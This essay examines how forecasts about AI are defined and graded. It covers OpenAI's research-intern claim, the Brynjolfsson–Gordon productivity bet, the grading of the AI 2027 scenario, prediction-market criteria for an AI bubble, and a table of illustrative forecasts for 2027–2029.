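OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. About six months before the deadline, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a rough definition of the term in an interview with MIT Technology Review. Hvylya's *OpenAI sets September deadline for its first autonomous AI research intern* quotes him describing a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days.

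On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". Its definition now covered "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The length of the tasks hadn't changed much since the interview, so it would be unfair to say OpenAI invented the test after seeing the result. But neither version set a success rate, a list of tasks or a limit on human help, and OpenAI judged the result itself. Many successful tasks of only four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and the same data could have counted as a failure under a stricter definition.

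An outside group could have settled the matter by choosing 40 research tasks that take skilled people two to five days and requiring the system to finish half of them unaided. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment research. People will have the same argument in March 2028 unless OpenAI or someone else sets the tasks and the pass mark soon.

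### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon's bet on productivity has a clear threshold. Brynjolfsson wins if American private nonfarm business productivity growth averages "over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, according to the Long Bets terms quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that reputation matters more. Gordon thought the threshold was high because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s.

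Brynjolfsson is well ahead. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, or about 16.6% in total. Growth of 1.8% a year for ten years comes to 19.5%, so he needs only about 0.8% a year over the remaining three and a quarter years, which is less than the 1.1% that Gordon considered weak.

In August 2026, before the strong third-quarter figures, 14 people on the forecasting website Metaculus put Brynjolfsson's chance of winning his bet that private nonfarm business productivity growth would average over 1.8% per year at 66%. That now looks low, because even if trend growth is only 1.5% a year, as it was from 2007 to 2019, he would still win about 80% of the time, allowing for normal variation.

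The bet has become a poor test of AI because Brynjolfsson can now win with such slow growth. Most of the gains came before companies used generative AI much. The economist Daniel Rock, who expects Brynjolfsson to win, thinks any effect of AI on today's productivity figures comes from the machine learning of the 2010s. The one-sentence terms also don't specify which revision of the data counts or whether growth during the first quarter of 2020 is included, although neither will matter unless the result is close.

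The writer Freddie deBoer has offered to bet that the American economy will still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes his complaint that fuzzy terms such as artificial general intelligence "let people move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer instead defines "normal" by a long list of measures, and he loses if any one of them goes outside its limit. The limits listed in *zeshen's Shortform* include unemployment of no more than 18% and productivity growth of no more than 8% in any year or 20% in three years.

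The terms are precise, but 20% in three years is 6.3% a year, nearly three times the average since 1947. AI could double productivity growth, which is transformative by some definitions, and the economy could still count as normal under these terms. If deBoer wins, that will rule out only the most extreme forecasts.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over AI research during 2027. The project included many numbers so that it could check the scenario later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, where 50% would mean that progress took twice as long as predicted.

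| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |

The 65% comes from averaging the results within categories, such as computing power, and then across them. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. The authors' choice is sensible, and it made their own forecast look worse.

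One of the grades depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's time horizon for coding, measured at an 80% success rate, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecast's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A forecaster should therefore archive the exact numbers and say in advance whether an error in a chart changes the forecast.

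A revised baseline caused a similar problem. The AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping research in early 2025, after METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Suppose it had first estimated that AI sped up research 1.3 times and predicted a rise to 1.5, but later decided that the speed-up had really gone from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain would match the prediction, but measured from the original 1.3 there would appear to be none. The AI Futures Project later suggested that this had arguably made the grade too harsh.

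The scenario also gives figures to watch for at the end of 2026, and some can already be checked. Its leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, and by early December the stock market valued it at about $2.2 trillion. In the scenario, AI speeds up research on AI software 1.9-fold, while METR's work implies a rough estimate of 1.7-fold for Anthropic. On these three measures, the scenario looks much closer to reality than it did at the start of the year. But revenue and valuation are weak evidence for its central claim, that AI systems will take over research in 2027.

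Authors who grade their own forecasts can be too lenient, even if these authors were not. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, gives each prediction one of six statuses, from "confirmed" to "not yet testable", and lists the evidence for and against it and what would change its status. The conditions for changing a status are the most useful part, because they commit the grader to criteria before new evidence arrives.

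### What counts as a crash

Questions about an AI crash are popular, but the people who write them have trouble defining a crash. A draft for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025) proposed a 30% fall in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc." and added that a burst would be "clear and unmistakeable after the fact". But Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, and people still disagree about what some past crashes meant.

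Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, a betting market with about $2.9 million of trades, is much more specific. It pays out if at least three of these events happen within 90 days, by the end of 2026:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund of semiconductor shares, closes 40% below its high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
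- The rent of an H100 chip stays at $1.00 an hour or less for five days on Silicon Data's index.
- Shares in TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro close 50% below their high.

Traders gave this a 12% chance in August. A severe fall in chip shares alone could satisfy three of the conditions, so the market could resolve as a burst bubble while AI revenue was still growing fast. An acquisition of OpenAI would also count towards a burst, even though it could be a great success for its investors. The rules are also unclear about whether an old fall "occurred" within the 90 days. Super Micro's shares, for example, had already fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak when the market opened in November 2025.

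The choice of companies mattered in July 2026. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026), from the data firm Dune, describes a 33% fall in South Korea's main share index that month, the largest on record, which hit the makers of memory chips for AI hardest. A leveraged AI investment fund lost 67%. None of the Korean memory makers is on Polymarket's list, and its market stayed open, even though people who had bet on a crash could reasonably think one had happened.

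Other questions rely on journalists to say whether a bubble has popped, so they partly measure which explanations are fashionable in the press. *AI bubble pops in 2026* counts a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 as a pop if major financial media blame an AI bubble. *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* requires three major outlets to use such a phrase, and one trader worried that a few prominent outlets could decide the result by how they chose to explain events.

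Revenue is a firmer basis for a forecast, provided the threshold is reasonable. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus, defines a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three results: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Both developers have already earned far more than their annual thresholds in single quarters of 2026, so Remmelt has lost $5,000. The two report that Remmelt thought the chance of a crash was roughly one in four and Marcus thought it was about 4%, so their Brier scores are 0.0625 and 0.0016. But OpenAI's revenue would have had to fall by 88% from its 2025 level to meet the first threshold. AI shares could have halved, and investors could have lost trillions of dollars, without a crash under these rules.

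All these questions concern prices or disasters, and few people bet on whether the investment is paying off. By August 2026, Armani had counted $230 million of trades on the valuations of AI companies, but only $124,000 on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and margins and Broadcom's AI revenue. A market with so little money in it can give an unreliable probability even if its question is precise.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

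The probabilities below are illustrative and do not come from any study. "Overpriced" means investors overpaid for AI assets in 2026. The last column shows the forecast of someone who gives transformative AI a 40% chance and overpricing a 50% chance.

| End of | Forecast | Latest value | Claim | If true | If false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI agents finish unaided at least half of 40 research tasks that take a skilled person a week | More than half of OpenAI's successful 4–8-hour tasks needed help | Transformative | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
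| 2027 | AI investment that year is at least 4 times final customers' spending on AI | 5.7 times | Overpriced | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2028 | Capability of leading developers' released models has grown at least 1.8 times as fast since October 2025 as in METR's baseline period | 1.4 times | Transformative | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2028 | The price of a finished job is down 70% from 2026 in at least 3 of 6 services, and buyers order twice as much of each | No baseline yet | Transformative | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
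| 2028 | Final customers spend less than $400 billion a year on AI | $175 billion | Overpriced | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 2028 | At least two large cloud companies write down AI equipment or shorten its assumed life | Assumed lives of 4–6 years | Overpriced | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 2029 | At least half of 40 or more AI-discovered drugs have passed phase 2 trials | 4 of 10 | Transformative | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
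| 2029 | American output per hour has grown at least 3.5% a year since 2026 | 2.4% in the latest year | Transformative | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Each row needs the same treatment as the productivity claim. The choice of source could decide the result for the investment ratio, because Azhar's narrower count of investment gives 3.7, which is already below the threshold. The forecast should use Goldman Sachs's and Exponential View's estimates for 2027, and be void if either stops publishing. Customers' spending should include the full price they pay through a cloud provider, counted once.

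The job-price forecast will be impossible to test unless somebody starts collecting prices soon, because no agency publishes the price of a finished job in translation, legal review or the other four services. A forecaster could define 20 standard jobs for each service and collect quotes for them from professional sellers now and again at the end of 2028. Independent experts would have to check that the cheaper work met the old standard. Job volumes are harder to collect, but large freelance platforms and translation companies could supply them under an agreement made in advance.

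An outside group has to choose the 40 research tasks, keep them secret from the developers, and publish a cryptographic hash of the list so that anyone can later confirm it hasn't changed. The capability forecast should use a public index of released models and specify the index's version, because adding new tests can change old scores. The drug forecast should use the definition of "AI-discovered" from the study that found 4 successes in 10, because companies tend to apply the label to molecules that people found.

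Each date in the table marks the end of the forecast period. The forecast should be judged later, because companies publish their 2027 accounts in early 2028 and drug results may take months to appear. Allowing four months for publication would cover most rows. Equipment write-downs should count only if they appear in audited accounts and the company attributes them to AI hardware. Otherwise, a reader could count the routine retirement of old servers.

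On the overall probabilities, two or three of the eight forecasts should come true. Someone who held those probabilities would learn something if six came true, even before working out which claim the results favour. They may learn only that one strong or weak year for AI affected several forecasts at once.
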